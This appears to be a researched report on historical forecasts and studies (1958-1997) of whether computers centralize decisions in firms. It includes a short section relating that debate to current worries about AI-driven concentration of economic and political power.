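# What past forecasts about computers and centralization teach about AI and the concentration of power

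## What does it mean to say that computers centralize power?

People have debated whether computers centralize power for about as long as commercial computers have existed. Large firms and government agencies bought their first machines in the 1950s, and in 1958 two management scholars, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, predicted that the new technology would move decisions towards the top of the firm. Other writers expected it to move decisions down, or to make no difference. People had the same argument about later kinds of computer and are now having it about artificial intelligence (AI), though many of them now worry less about firms than about whole economies and states.

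Part of the disagreement over whether computers centralize power has always been about what "centralization" means. People have used the word for a manager losing the right to hire staff, a firm moving its machines into one building, an industry shrinking to three sellers and a country falling under one ruler. Each of these can happen without the others.

### Decisions and levels

The usual definition of centralization goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon (1954), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in organizing the controller's department*, a study of how companies organize their accounting. An organization is "centralized to the extent that decisions are made at relatively high levels", and decentralized to the extent that top managers delegate important decisions to the executives below them. For example, a bank whose branch managers can approve a $50,000 loan is more decentralized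 about loans than one whose managers must send every loan to head office. Centralization is a matter of degree, and the same bank can be centralized about loans and decentralized about hiring.

According to Zannetos and Sertel's *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (1970), most later writers who offered a definition followed Simon's. The two researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought his definition was poorly suited to studying computers. Comparing the levels at which decisions are made would work well if the decisions stayed the same, but new technology changes them. Suppose computers let junior managers make investment and product decisions that only top managers could make before. Measured by level, the firm has decentralized. But the top managers will probably use the freed time to work on planning problems they used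 to treat as beyond their control, while programs take over some of the routine work in the middle. The set of decisions has changed, so comparing levels before and after shows little about whether the firm has centralized. If every new technology changes the decisions, the only safe finding is that the technology has changed, which was already known.

Zannetos and Sertel also criticized their colleague Charles Myers, who had argued that computerized control systems centralize a firm because senior managers design them. They replied that senior managers also make the decision to decentralize. They joked that, by Myers's reasoning, one could prove that decentralized organizations do not exist.

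They proposed judging centralization by how much judgement a unit has left once the higher level has set its objectives. By this measure, a profit center, a division that head office tells only to make money, is the extreme of decentralization, because its objective is nearly the same as the firm's. They added that an organization cannot be called centralized in absolute terms, only more or less centralized than it was before or than some other organization. They admitted that they had not yet tried the approach on real firms, and it is hard to see how an interviewer would put a number on the judgement a unit has left. Their objection still holds even if their proposal is hard to apply. Anyone who reads that computers moved decisions down should ask whether those decisions still mattered, and what the people at the top were doing instead.

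### Four meanings of centralization

Simon defines centralization by who makes the decisions inside an organization, and "centralization" on its own has that meaning in the rest of this report.

The location of an organization's computers is weak evidence about who makes the decisions. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, distinguished control of decisions from the physical location of equipment and from the place of a function, such as accounting, in the organization's structure. A firm can keep its machines in one basement and let every department choose what to run on them. Zannetos and Sertel compared the computer center to a university library, which holds the books in one place without centralizing research. They also compared it to a power plant, whose staff could cut off everyone's heat in winter but seldom try to exploit this. King, however, found that arguments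 over where to put computers were usually framed in terms of cost but were mostly about control. He noted that organizations often arrange their computing to match their existing structure, but some disregard that structure or use computing to change it.

Industry concentration means that a few firms hold a large share of an industry's sales. The simplest measure, C4, adds up the shares of the four largest firms. Another, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each firm's share before adding. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) points out that C4 misses how sales are divided among the four largest firms. For example, an industry with four firms at 20% each and twenty at 1% has the same C4, 80%, as an industry with one firm at 65%, three at 5% and twenty at 1%. But the index is 1,620 in the first industry and 4,320 in the second. Neither measure shows how a firm's head office treats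 its branch managers.

Power concentration means that a few people or organizations gain lasting control over an economy or a state, with weak checks on them. Industry concentration can lead to it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. But this is a claim about what tends to happen. A firm can dominate the market for zips without gaining much influence over a government, so the link has to be shown in each case.

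### An invented grocery chain

Suppose a grocery chain has 40 shops in a region with 200 independent grocers. Its headquarters chooses the stock and sets the prices, because only headquarters has the sales figures, and shop managers may spend up to $200 without asking. The chain then buys a computer system, with machines at headquarters and a terminal in every shop. Managers can now see what sold yesterday. Headquarters lets them order their own stock, set some of their own prices, hire their own staff and spend up to $5,000. It also dismisses half of its regional supervisors, since the shops call them less. Shelves are fuller and prices lower than before, and customers notice. Ten years later, 150 of the independents have closed, and the chain has 90 shops and 60% of the region's grocery sales, up from 15%.

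This is decentralization inside the chain, but the computers are centralized and the industry has become far more concentrated. Political power has not moved so far, because the same voters elect the same council. It might move later if the council becomes more willing to grant planning permission to the region's largest private employer.

The 150 grocers who closed had decided for themselves what to stock. The 50 new shop managers have a good deal of freedom, but headquarters gave it to them and can take it back. Decisions about groceries have therefore moved up across the region as a whole, but down within the chain. A researcher who interviews the chain's managers about their authority will record only the move down. This is how studies of authority within firms can seem to contradict studies of concentration across firms even when both are right.

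A shop manager with new freedom from headquarters might use the same computer system to time the shelf-stackers and dictate the order of their tasks. In Zannetos and Sertel's terms, the shop is then decentralized "from without", in its relation to headquarters, and centralized "from within".

If the 200 independents had instead survived by all renting the same ordering software from one supplier, grocery retailing would have stayed unconcentrated and each owner would still have decided what to sell, but one company would have controlled the machines they all relied on.

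### How researchers measure authority

Authority is hard to observe from outside, so most researchers either ask people about it or look for some visible trace. A good example of asking is the survey behind Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. In the summer of 2006 interviewers telephoned the managers of manufacturing plants, and the analysis covers roughly 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well each firm was doing. Three of the questions used a scale from 1 to 5:

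| Decision | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a permanent shop-floor worker | Plant has no authority, even to replace someone who leaves | Headquarters must sign off, and usually does | Plant manager decides alone |
| Introducing a new product | Headquarters decides | Plant and headquarters decide jointly | Plant decides |
| Sales and marketing | Headquarters runs all of it | Plant and headquarters split it | Plant runs all of it |

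In a fourth question, interviewers asked for the largest investment the plant could make without prior authorization. If a manager answered zero, the interviewer asked whether the plant could at least buy a new computer. Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. For the workers below the plant manager, they asked who sets the pace of work and who allocates tasks, again on a scale from 1 (managers alone) to 5 (workers alone). They counted workers as autonomous only if the workers mostly decided both. Workers mostly set the pace in only 11% of cases and mostly allocated the tasks in only 12%.

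Questions like these partly meet the objection of Zannetos and Sertel, because they compare firms on the same specific decision. But a plant manager who hires freely yet receives new production targets from headquarters every morning gets the same score for hiring as one whom headquarters leaves alone.

Visible signs of centralization, such as pay, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the 1960s Whisler inferred that a firm was centralizing if the top few percent of managers drew a growing share of all salaries. Zannetos and Sertel objected that this share could also rise when the people at the very top delegated more to those just beneath them, who still belong to the top group. Whisler also found a company that had a policy of decentralizing, yet its divisions were becoming more centralized by his pay measure. The proposed explanation was that the division heads might have gained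 authority at the expense of both headquarters and their own subordinates.

The number of management layers is just as ambiguous. Whisler took the removal of a layer as a sign of centralization. Zannetos and Sertel took it as decentralization, because they thought each remaining layer would have a wider range of decisions. The span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager, is also ambiguous. A manager may be able to handle twelve subordinates instead of eight because the subordinates solve more problems alone. Or they may bring the manager more problems than before, each of which now takes a two-minute message to settle. Counts of layers and spans are therefore best read alongside direct evidence about who decides.

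### From the mainframe to AI

The technology changed several times while researchers were trying to measure its effects. In the 1950s and 1960s, computing was done on mainframes, which were so expensive that most organizations kept them in one central department. Smaller and cheaper minicomputers spread in the 1970s. *Distributed Processing* (Kinnear, 1980) described the move towards decentralized systems as a radical departure, since data-processing professionals had until then designed, run and largely controlled most applications. Personal computers reached people's desks in the 1980s, and the internet connected those computers in the 1990s. From the mid-2000s, cloud computing moved much of the work back into large data centers, whose owners rent out capacity. The most capable AI models of the 2020s mostly run in such data centers too.

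### What people fear from AI

When people speak of AI and the concentration of power, they usually mean control over economies and states. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named it as one of the two main dangers facing AI, alongside losing control of the systems themselves (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines an extreme form, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain so much economic, political or military power, or power over what people believe, that most people lose theirs, and the new order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A firm with 60% of a market does not meet the last condition, and neither does a government that can still lose an election.

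The world is a long way from that today. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but also that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Accounts differ on who would end up in charge. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers a leading AI company, but notes that the top few companies were still within months of one another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a small group using AI to seize a government. The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a risk of roughly 23% that control of the future falls to a group of under 25 people, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its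 controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government; routes involving only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%. These figures rest largely on the author's gut estimates.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry that is often confused with this one. They argue that people in general could lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, even if no small group ends up in power.

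In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, and 23.5% put "power centralization" among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Those who rated its severity gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 11% if they took pragmatic precautions. The 18% covers more than the risk of a permanent oligarchy, because the survey's definition of power centralization also included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

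## What did forecasters predict, and on what reasoning?

Leavitt and Whisler published *Management in the 1980's* in the Harvard Business Review in November 1958, when most firms with a computer had owned it for only a few years. They used a new term, "information technology", to cover three things: machines that process large amounts of data quickly, the use of statistics and mathematics to make decisions (such as finding the cheapest way to supply forty shops from three warehouses), and programs that simulate higher-order thinking. These programs were still mostly experimental, but Leavitt and Whisler took them seriously enough to repeat a forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years.

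Their predictions for the 1980s therefore assumed machines that could share in a manager's judgement as well as print pay slips. Anyone who tests the predictions against the payroll and inventory systems of the 1960s is testing them before machines could share in that judgement.

### Leavitt and Whisler's four predictions

1. Planning would move upward. Earlier in the century, industrial engineers had taken the planning of manual work away from the workers who did it. Leavitt and Whisler expected new specialists, such as operations researchers, to do the same to middle managers, who would then spend more of their time applying rules.
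2. Large firms would recentralize, with top managers taking a bigger share of the innovation and planning.
3. Middle management would split. Some jobs would need less skill and autonomy and would lose pay and status, while others would move up into the top group.
4. The line between the top group and everyone below it would harden, until it was as difficult to cross as the line between hourly workers and their supervisors.

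They pictured the resulting firm as a football balanced on a church bell. The football represents the top group, whose members argue and invent among themselves, and the bell represents everyone else.

These predictions depended on why firms had decentralized. Large American companies had spent the previous few decades handing authority to divisions. Leavitt and Whisler thought this was "largely negatively motivated". They believed top managers had delegated because they could not keep up with the information that a large firm produces. Many managers considered decentralization good practice, but if Leavitt and Whisler were right, a machine that could process the information would remove the reason for it.

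They did see other reasons to delegate, since a decentralized firm trains future executives and may get more cooperation from its staff. But they expected top managers to care more about the chance to control middle managers. This is the weakest step in the argument because it is a guess about what executives want, and most of the article's later critics disagreed with it about the reasons for delegating.

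Leavitt soon softened his position. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, a talk to training directors, Leavitt (1963) no longer thought that there was one best structure for a firm. He expected research departments to stay fluid while routine production kept a more fixed form. He still expected more information to collect in central places, and so fewer and bigger decisions. His example was the automated power plant, where one operator controls a lot of expensive equipment and finds the job both more powerful and more worrying than the old one. He also expected managers to find out much sooner whether a decision had been good, which would help them learn but make their mistakes harder to hide.

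### Machines in place of managers

In *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960), Simon asked which jobs people would still do. Langlois (2002) revisits the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization. He did not conclude that they would, because who does a job depends on comparative advantage, meaning where each worker's advantage is largest, and not simply on who is better at it.

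Simon reasoned that firms would use computers where their advantage over people was greatest, even if computers were better at every job. In his example, computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. An hour of machine time then saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, so firms will use the machines for bookkeeping. Bookkeepers become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one. By the same reasoning, computers would make investment decisions and executives would handle employees' grievances. Simon thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving, which he expected machines to match within a decade.

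The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If a firm could cheaply get as many machines as it wanted for both jobs, the ranking would do little to protect the stenographers.

Leavitt returned to the subject with David Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, published in a 1967 volume on computers and management edited by Charles Myers. They started from the observation that similar tasks produce similar organizations. Almost any firm that has to prepare a large payroll will end up with clerks, fixed steps and a supervisor, and almost any firm deciding whether to build a new plant will end up with something like a committee. They argued that a computer program is another kind of structure for doing the same task. It has a master routine that hands out work, checks for errors and puts the results together, much as a supervisor does. A program can therefore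 replace a whole group of people, including their supervisor.

Their example was the Westinghouse Telecomputer Center. When one of more than 100 sales offices sent in an order, the computer found the nearest warehouse with the goods, produced the shipping papers and the invoice, and worked out whether to restock. Processing took less than three seconds on average. The system had replaced several classes of clerks, stock controllers and supervisors.

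Klahr and Leavitt expected programs to move up from such work towards the top of the firm, but only once the programs could deal with problems that nobody had clearly defined. That would take heuristic programs, which make a problem manageable by using good but fallible guesses. The heuristic programs of 1967 were too narrowly focused for this. A good foreman notices things that are not part of the scheduling problem, and a program that works only on that problem will miss them. Klahr and Leavitt thought a "heuristic spurt" would follow in a few years. Meanwhile, they saw information moving to central stores but were less sure that decisions would move with it, since people at every level could draw on the same store.

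### Better information at the top

James Emery, at MIT, made the most careful argument for centralization. *The Impact of Information Technology on Organization* (Emery, 1964) described a firm as a hierarchy of plans. Headquarters sets a quarterly schedule for a factory, the factory turns it into weekly schedules for departments, and each department decides who does what each day. At every level, a manager adds information by choosing one of the plans that the level above allows. Emery called a firm centralized if most of the information in the final plan comes from the higher levels.

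Emery compared this with Claude Shannon's measure of information, which depends on how many alternatives a choice rules out. By that measure, a scheduler who picks one of 1,024 permitted schedules adds ten bits, and one who picks between two adds one bit. He admitted that nobody could count the permitted plans in a real firm, and that the definition ignores how much each choice matters.

Emery argued that headquarters had left so many options open because it planned with rough totals, and detailed orders based on rough totals do harm. Headquarters therefore let its units run fairly independently, which required buffer stocks and spare capacity and meant missing some savings. The alternative was closer coordination, which required spending money on collecting data and calculating. Because computers cut that cost, Emery expected firms to coordinate more. Planners at the top could try out a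 schedule on a detailed model, find out, for example, that the paint shop could not keep up, and change the schedule before anyone had to carry it out. Their orders would be more detailed and more realistic, so managers lower down would need less freedom to correct them.

Emery gave less support for one step in this argument, the claim that high-level managers would use their new capacity. He saw "no reason to suppose" that they would not, which is roughly what Leavitt and Whisler had guessed. He did give a reason why they should use it, which was that the plans would be better.

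Emery's most useful point for anyone studying the question is that middle managers can have more real choice even after headquarters tightens its control. A scheduler who is permitted ten thousand schedules may have time to work out only three. If headquarters permits only five hundred but provides a computer, the same scheduler may be able to compare fifty, and will probably tell an interviewer that they have more choice than before.

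Emery also rejected the argument, made by some writers, that computers would lead to decentralization because top managers could watch their subordinates closely and so could safely leave decisions to them. He replied that a manager watched this way is free only to take actions that superiors would approve, which any reasonable definition would count as centralization. The answer depends largely on whether superiors actually step in, and neither side could settle that by reasoning.

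Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* ("EDP" is electronic data processing), added a mechanism that requires no clever planning. A shared system works only if everyone enters data in the same way and acts on the results, so people lower in the organization have less discretion. It can also change who learns things first. Myers described a manufacturer whose 25 parts depots sent their daily records to a central computer. Depot managers had once been able to ask a stock clerk what was on the shelves, but under the new system they waited at least five working days to learn what the records meant, and the home office knew sooner. The general manager called the main benefit "discipline". Depot managers lost independence but gained reports that their colleagues could no longer easily falsify.

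Whisler, who co-wrote the 1958 article, was more certain by the time of Myers's 1967 volume. Zannetos and Sertel recount him saying that whenever he looked into a company with computers he saw change, "always in the direction of centralization".

### The case for decentralization, and for no change

The opposing case appeared early and in the same journal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *IT in the 1990s* lists Melvin Anshen's *The Manager and the Black Box* (1960) among works on centralization and John Burlingame's *Information Technology and Decentralization* (1961) among works on decentralization.

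The simplest way computers can decentralize decisions is by making information as easy for junior people to get as for senior ones. Myers describes a bank where a senior official had been reviewing investment decisions. Once a computer could supply the analysis, the bank no longer needed the review, and the decisions stayed at a lower level. But in another company, the president used a daily computer report to telephone a foreman directly and ask about a variation in performance. Managers in a third company thought decisions would move down "if top management will show restraint". In these cases, computers gave both junior and senior people more information, and where decisions were made depended on how the people at the top used it.

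Other forecasters based their predictions less on information than on human motives and values. According to Zannetos and Sertel, Jay Forrester and Charles DeCarlo expected decentralization because of social pressure, human values and the need to give individuals a reason to innovate. On this view, firms delegate because delegation has benefits of its own, which cheap computing does not remove.

In Myers's 1967 volume, John Dearden of Harvard Business School predicted that computers would bring "no significant change" in how much authority top managers delegate. He accepted that computers would improve operational work such as production scheduling, but doubted that they would do much for the budgets top managers use to control their divisions. The problem with those budgets, he thought, was how firms collected the data, and processing bad data faster would not help.

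Zannetos and Sertel drew a distinction that partly explains why these forecasters disagreed. If top managers know how the parts of the firm affect one another but cannot work through all the consequences, a computer can do that for them, and the firm will centralize. If nobody at the top knows how the parts affect one another, because the market keeps changing or because the knowledge comes only from doing the work, there is nothing to program, and the firm still has to leave its units alone to learn. Leavitt and Whisler were thinking mostly of the first case. A single firm can face both, for instance the first in its warehouses and the second in its research laboratory.

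### Markets in place of managers

Earlier forecasters had asked which level of a firm would make decisions. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, the MIT researchers Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) asked whether the firm would make those decisions at all, or would buy what it needed from someone else. They published the full argument in 1987.

A car maker can produce its own headlights or buy them from whichever supplier offers the best deal. Buying tends to lower production costs, because a supplier can spread its machinery over many customers. But it raises coordination costs, because the buyer must find suppliers, compare them and guard against being cheated. Suppose a headlight costs $100 to make in-house plus $10 to coordinate, and $90 to buy plus $24 to coordinate. The firm makes its own, for $110 rather than $114. If computers halve both coordination costs, making a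 headlight costs $105 and buying one costs $102, so the firm switches to buying.

More generally, if computers multiply all coordination costs by a fraction *k*, buying is cheaper when

*P*(firm) − *P*(market) > *k* × [*C*(market) − *C*(firm)],

where *P* is the production cost and *C* the original coordination cost. Markets usually have the lower *P* and the higher *C*, so both sides are positive. As *k* falls, the right-hand side shrinks and more products cross the line. The result does not require computers to help markets more in percentage terms. An equal percentage cut is enough, because markets had more coordination cost to lose. It could fail if computers cut coordination costs inside firms by a much larger percentage.

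Malone and colleagues pointed to airlines, where computerized reservation systems had helped travel agents double their share of bookings from 35% to 70%. They expected exceptions for products that are custom-made and hard to describe, where computers would tie a buyer more closely to one supplier, for instance through shared design databases.

Malone and colleagues also considered who would own the new markets. An airline had built one of the first reservation systems to show all carriers' flights, and it listed its own flights first. Competitors and regulators eventually forced such systems to drop the bias, but their owners kept charging other airlines for the service. Malone and colleagues expected market owners in many industries to lose the power to steer customers in the same way, but to keep earning income from every seller.

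In *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects*, Malone (1986) used a mathematical model to predict how cheaper coordination would change organizations. He treated a firm as a set of tasks and the people or machines that process them, and compared structures by the capacity they need, the messages required to assign the work, and the damage when one processor fails. He concluded that organizations would reverse the changes of the previous century, in which American business had moved from small firms in markets to large firms with one department per function, and then to firms with a separate division for each product. In reverse, firms with product divisions would return to central departments before moving to markets, so some could centralize along the way.

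### Drucker's orchestra

Like Leavitt and Whisler, the management writer Peter Drucker expected middle management to shrink, but he thought its decisions would move to lower levels of the firm instead of to the top. In *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988), he predicted that within 20 years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers.

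His reason was that whole layers of managers "neither make decisions nor lead". They relay information, collecting reports from below, tidying them and passing them up, so a firm that organizes its information properly can do without them. When a large defense contractor asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from, it found that perhaps 6 of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked those questions before.

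Drucker also thought that knowledge was moving out of headquarters. Big companies kept their experts in staff departments there, but he expected future experts to work in operations, in teams, and to direct themselves. He compared such a firm to an orchestra. Several hundred specialists can play directly to one conductor, who probably couldn't play a note on the French horn, because they all have the same score.

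Drucker's best example was the British administration of India, which used no computers. The British ran India with about 1,000 civil servants, and each of nine provincial secretaries had at least 100 district officers reporting directly to him. Every month, each officer wrote down what he had expected to happen in each of four tasks, what had actually happened, and why the two differed. The secretary replied in full. One secretary could supervise so many officers because their tasks were few and clear. But a business, as Drucker conceded, has to write its plan as it operates, and somebody must decide what goes into that plan. In the organization he predicted, specialists choose how to do the work, but management still sets the goals and compares the results with them. He also worried about where top executives would come from once the middle-management jobs that had trained them were gone.

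### How to tell the forecasts apart

Emery joked that a forecaster can avoid being wrong by hedging enough and relying on other people's bad memories. Simon and Drucker at least gave dates. The others mostly gave only a direction of change, but the mechanism behind each forecast implies that some outcome should not occur if the forecast is right.

Some obvious tests don't distinguish between the forecasts. A fall in the number of middle managers would fit Drucker's forecast, but also the view that headquarters has taken over their decisions. A central database fits nearly every forecast. Malone and colleagues could also be right about markets while Leavitt and Whisler were right about headquarters, if firms bought more from outside and controlled their remaining operations more tightly.

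| Forecaster | Date | Where decisions go | Mechanism | What would have shown the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Up, to top managers and their specialists | Top managers can at last handle the information | In the 1980s, middle managers in heavily computerized firms decide as much as before, on matters of equal weight |
| Simon | 1960 | From people to machines, job by job | Machines become able to do every job, and firms use them where their relative edge is largest | In 1985, machines still cannot do some jobs at any price; or firms put scarce machines where their edge is smallest |
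| Burlingame, Forrester and DeCarlo | 1961–1967 | Down | Computers can inform junior staff, and people innovate when they have freedom | Firms give local managers better information and at the same time take decisions away from them |
| Emery | 1964 | Up | Cheap calculation makes detailed central plans realistic | Headquarters has detailed models but leaves lower managers as many permitted options as before |
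| Myers | 1965 | Up | Shared systems impose common rules, and headquarters sees results first | Local managers have more discretion in firms with integrated systems than in similar firms without them |
| Dearden | 1967 | No change | Faster processing does not fix the data behind budgets | Top managers in most computerized firms clearly delegate more, or clearly less |
| Klahr and Leavitt | 1967 | From groups of people to programs, starting low and moving up | A program is another structure for the same task | Programs can do a group's whole task cheaply, yet firms keep the group as it was |
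| Malone and colleagues | 1986–1987 | Out of the firm, into markets | Markets have more coordination cost to lose | Coordination gets cheaper, but firms make a growing share of their standard, easily described inputs themselves |
| Drucker | 1988 | Down, to specialists | Relays become unnecessary, and knowledge sits with those who do the work | In 2008, large firms have more than half the levels or a third of the managers; or the layers go but specialists still take detailed orders |

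## What did studies from 1960 to 1997 find, and why did they disagree?

Within two years of Leavitt and Whisler's article, researchers were visiting offices to see whether the forecasts were coming true. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) later collected sixteen studies from 1960 to 1988 on how computers affected middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. The studies also disagreed about whether decisions had moved up or down the hierarchy.

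### Studies that found centralization

For a study published in 1960, Hoos interviewed union representatives and office workers of every rank, from top managers to keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards. They described firms using computers to combine separate functions and units, which moved decisions to higher levels of the organization. The firms also merged middle managers' jobs and ended up with substantially fewer middle managers.

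In the same year, Mann and Williams reported on a power company that had moved its customer accounts to a computer. Managers at all levels told them that authority had moved up and that the company had become more formal. The company had cut some tedious jobs and some higher-level jobs that involved minor decisions. But the range of job grades stayed the same, and the remaining jobs were more varied than those it cut. Leavitt and Whisler had expected many of the remaining middle jobs to become duller.

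Whisler tested his own 1958 forecast on insurance companies (19, by Pinsonneault and Kraemer's count) and published the results in 1970. In interviews, he found fewer levels of management, decisions made higher up, and more routine work for the middle managers who stayed. His results matched the forecast more closely than those of any other early study.

Insurance was an easy test, however. Zannetos and Sertel pointed out that Whisler, Myers and others had done most of their research in that industry, where firms sold standard policies, followed fixed procedures and seldom had to decide anything quickly. Head offices discouraged staff from departing from central policy. They had always wanted to run their firms from the center and had delegated only because they could not process the paperwork. Whisler's results are therefore good evidence about firms that delegated for that reason, but not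 about firms that relied on local knowledge.

A much later study of a different technology also found centralization. Crowston, Malone and Lin (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, studied a company that had introduced computer conferencing, an early form of group messaging, while merging two divisions that handled pay and benefits. Decisions moved up the hierarchy, and the company had fewer middle managers in charge of operations but more specialists at higher levels. Total staff numbers did not change. Merging two divisions usually eliminates some management jobs anyway, so it is hard to know how much of this the software caused.

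### Studies that found decentralization

Researchers who compared larger numbers of organizations mostly got the opposite result. Meyer (1968) compared 254 organizations, which Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe as city, county and state governments. They were probably single agencies, since Meyer calls them agencies in the subtitle of *Bureaucratic Structure and Authority* (1972). Those with automated systems had more levels of hierarchy, especially in the middle, and each first-line supervisor had more subordinates. They also seemed to delegate more.

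*Automation, Size, and the Locus of Decision Making* (Klatzky, 1970) is more informative because it offers a mechanism and tests part of it. Klatzky studied 53 state employment agencies in the United States and expected, like Leavitt and Whisler, that larger agencies would delegate more and that agencies with more automation would be more centralized. Instead, agencies with more automation were much more decentralized, and larger agencies were slightly more centralized.

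This was puzzling because the decisions were about hiring, and the agencies used computers only for their most routine tasks. Klatzky explained it as a "cascade effect". Computers first take over routine problems at the lowest level, which gives first-line supervisors time for decisions they had been forced to send up to their superiors. This frees some of their superiors' time, and the same happens at each level up to the director, who delegates some authority in order to concentrate on long-range planning and relations with other organizations. The managers just below the director now have more to do, so they pass some of their own routine decisions down, and their subordinates do the same.

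Klatzky measured delegation of a higher-level decision and a lower-level one. Automation was linked to delegation of the lower-level decision only through delegation of the higher-level one, as one would expect if authority moves down a step at a time. Klatzky also found that neither the size of an agency nor the formality of its personnel procedures could explain why automation and delegation went together.

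George (1986) found a similar pattern in 224 city governments, where more sophisticated computer systems went with more decentralization. But he thought this was because lower-level managers with time to spare had sought more authority. A survey cannot easily separate his explanation from Klatzky's, since both predict more delegation where there is more computing. Researchers would have to follow particular decisions as they moved and see who had asked for the change. Both explanations also assume that the organization keeps the people whose time the computer has freed, when it could dismiss them instead.

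Pfeffer and Leblebici (1977) compared 38 small manufacturing organizations. Those with more computing had more levels and departments, and seemed to delegate more. But according to Crowston and colleagues, Pfeffer and Leblebici also noted that small firms are usually more centralized than large ones, so a computer that reduces the workforce may centralize a firm indirectly. If so, a computer could lead a firm to delegate more while also centralizing it by making it smaller, and a study's result would depend partly on whether it adjusted for size.

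Blau and colleagues (1976) compared 110 manufacturing companies in New Jersey. Companies that had automated more of their administrative work had more levels, more managers and fewer subordinates per manager. Decisions tended to be decentralized when the computer was on site, at the plant or division, and centralized when it was somewhere else, usually at head office. This is perhaps the most useful result of the period, because both patterns appeared in one sample, so differences between researchers, definitions or decades cannot explain the contrast.

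### What the sixteen studies measured

Some researchers found little change of any kind. Robey (1981) studied management support systems in eight organizations in five countries, and most of the organizations kept the same formal structure. The systems tended to reinforce the existing distribution of authority, a pattern that researchers on local government call reinforcement politics. Where the structure did change, control tended to become more centralized.

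Pinsonneault and Kraemer counted Robey's study among the seven that pointed to fewer middle managers. Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, had cited Robey for the view that computers sometimes leave the distribution of power unchanged, sometimes reinforce it and sometimes aid decentralization. The count of seven against nine depends a good deal on how reviewers classify such studies, and it combines results about the number of managers with results about their authority.

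| Study | Organizations | Managers or levels | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counted as fewer managers** | | | |
| Hoos, 1960 | Offices in several industries | Fewer managers | Up |
| Mann and Williams, 1960 | One power company | Job grades unchanged | Up |
| Whisler, 1970 | 19 insurance companies | Fewer levels | Up |
| Robey, 1981 | 8 organizations, 5 countries | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged, otherwise up |
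| Foster and Flynn, 1984 | General Motors | Future cuts thought possible | Top managers could bypass the middle for information |
| Crowston and colleagues, 1986 | Two merging divisions | Fewer line managers, more specialists | Up |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 1988 | US industries, 1975–1985 | Fewer managers | Out to markets |
| **Counted as more managers** | | | |
| Lee, 1964 | One shoe manufacturer | Over 22% more managers, 17% fewer clerks | Not reported |
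| Shaul, 1964 | 8 companies | Job profile unchanged | Middle managers had broader jobs |
| Meyer, 1968 | 254 government units | More levels | Down |
| Klatzky, 1970 | 53 employment agencies | Not reported | Down |
| Blau and colleagues, 1976 | 110 manufacturers | More managers and levels | Down with on-site computers, up with head-office ones |
| Pfeffer and Leblebici, 1977 | 38 small manufacturers | More levels | Down |
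| Björn-Andersen and Pedersen, 1980 | One radio and television maker | Not reported | Direct users gained influence, but all users lost discretion |
| George, 1986 | 224 city governments | Not reported | Down |
| Millman and Hartwick, 1987 | 75 managers in 14 organizations | Not reported | Managers felt freer and more responsible |

Only five of the sixteen studies clearly reported a change in the number of managers. Three found fewer (Hoos, Crowston and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and colleagues) and two found more (Lee, Blau and colleagues). The rest reported on levels, authority or the content of jobs, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer inferred the effect on the number of managers. Some of these inferences are weak. Foster and Flynn only speculated that General Motors might eventually combine jobs, and broader jobs for managers do not necessarily mean more managers.

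Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the nine studies were stronger as a group, because they covered more sectors and most were more systematic. They judged that computers had probably increased the number of middle managers but would not draw a firm conclusion.

### Why the studies disagreed

Carter (1984), cited by Crowston and colleagues, noticed that studies done before 1970 favored centralization and later ones decentralization, perhaps because organizations had become used to computers or the computers had improved. The sixteen studies give this little support, though it is plausible, since the early studies were of mainframes. Of the five published before 1970, two pointed to fewer managers and three to more. Of the nine published after 1970, four pointed to fewer and five to more. On authority alone, the early studies do lean towards centralization, but only by two studies to one. *Impact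 of Information Technology on Organizations* (Wijnhoven and Wassenaar, 1990) described eleven organizations in banking, services, government and industry whose systems had mostly helped them centralize.

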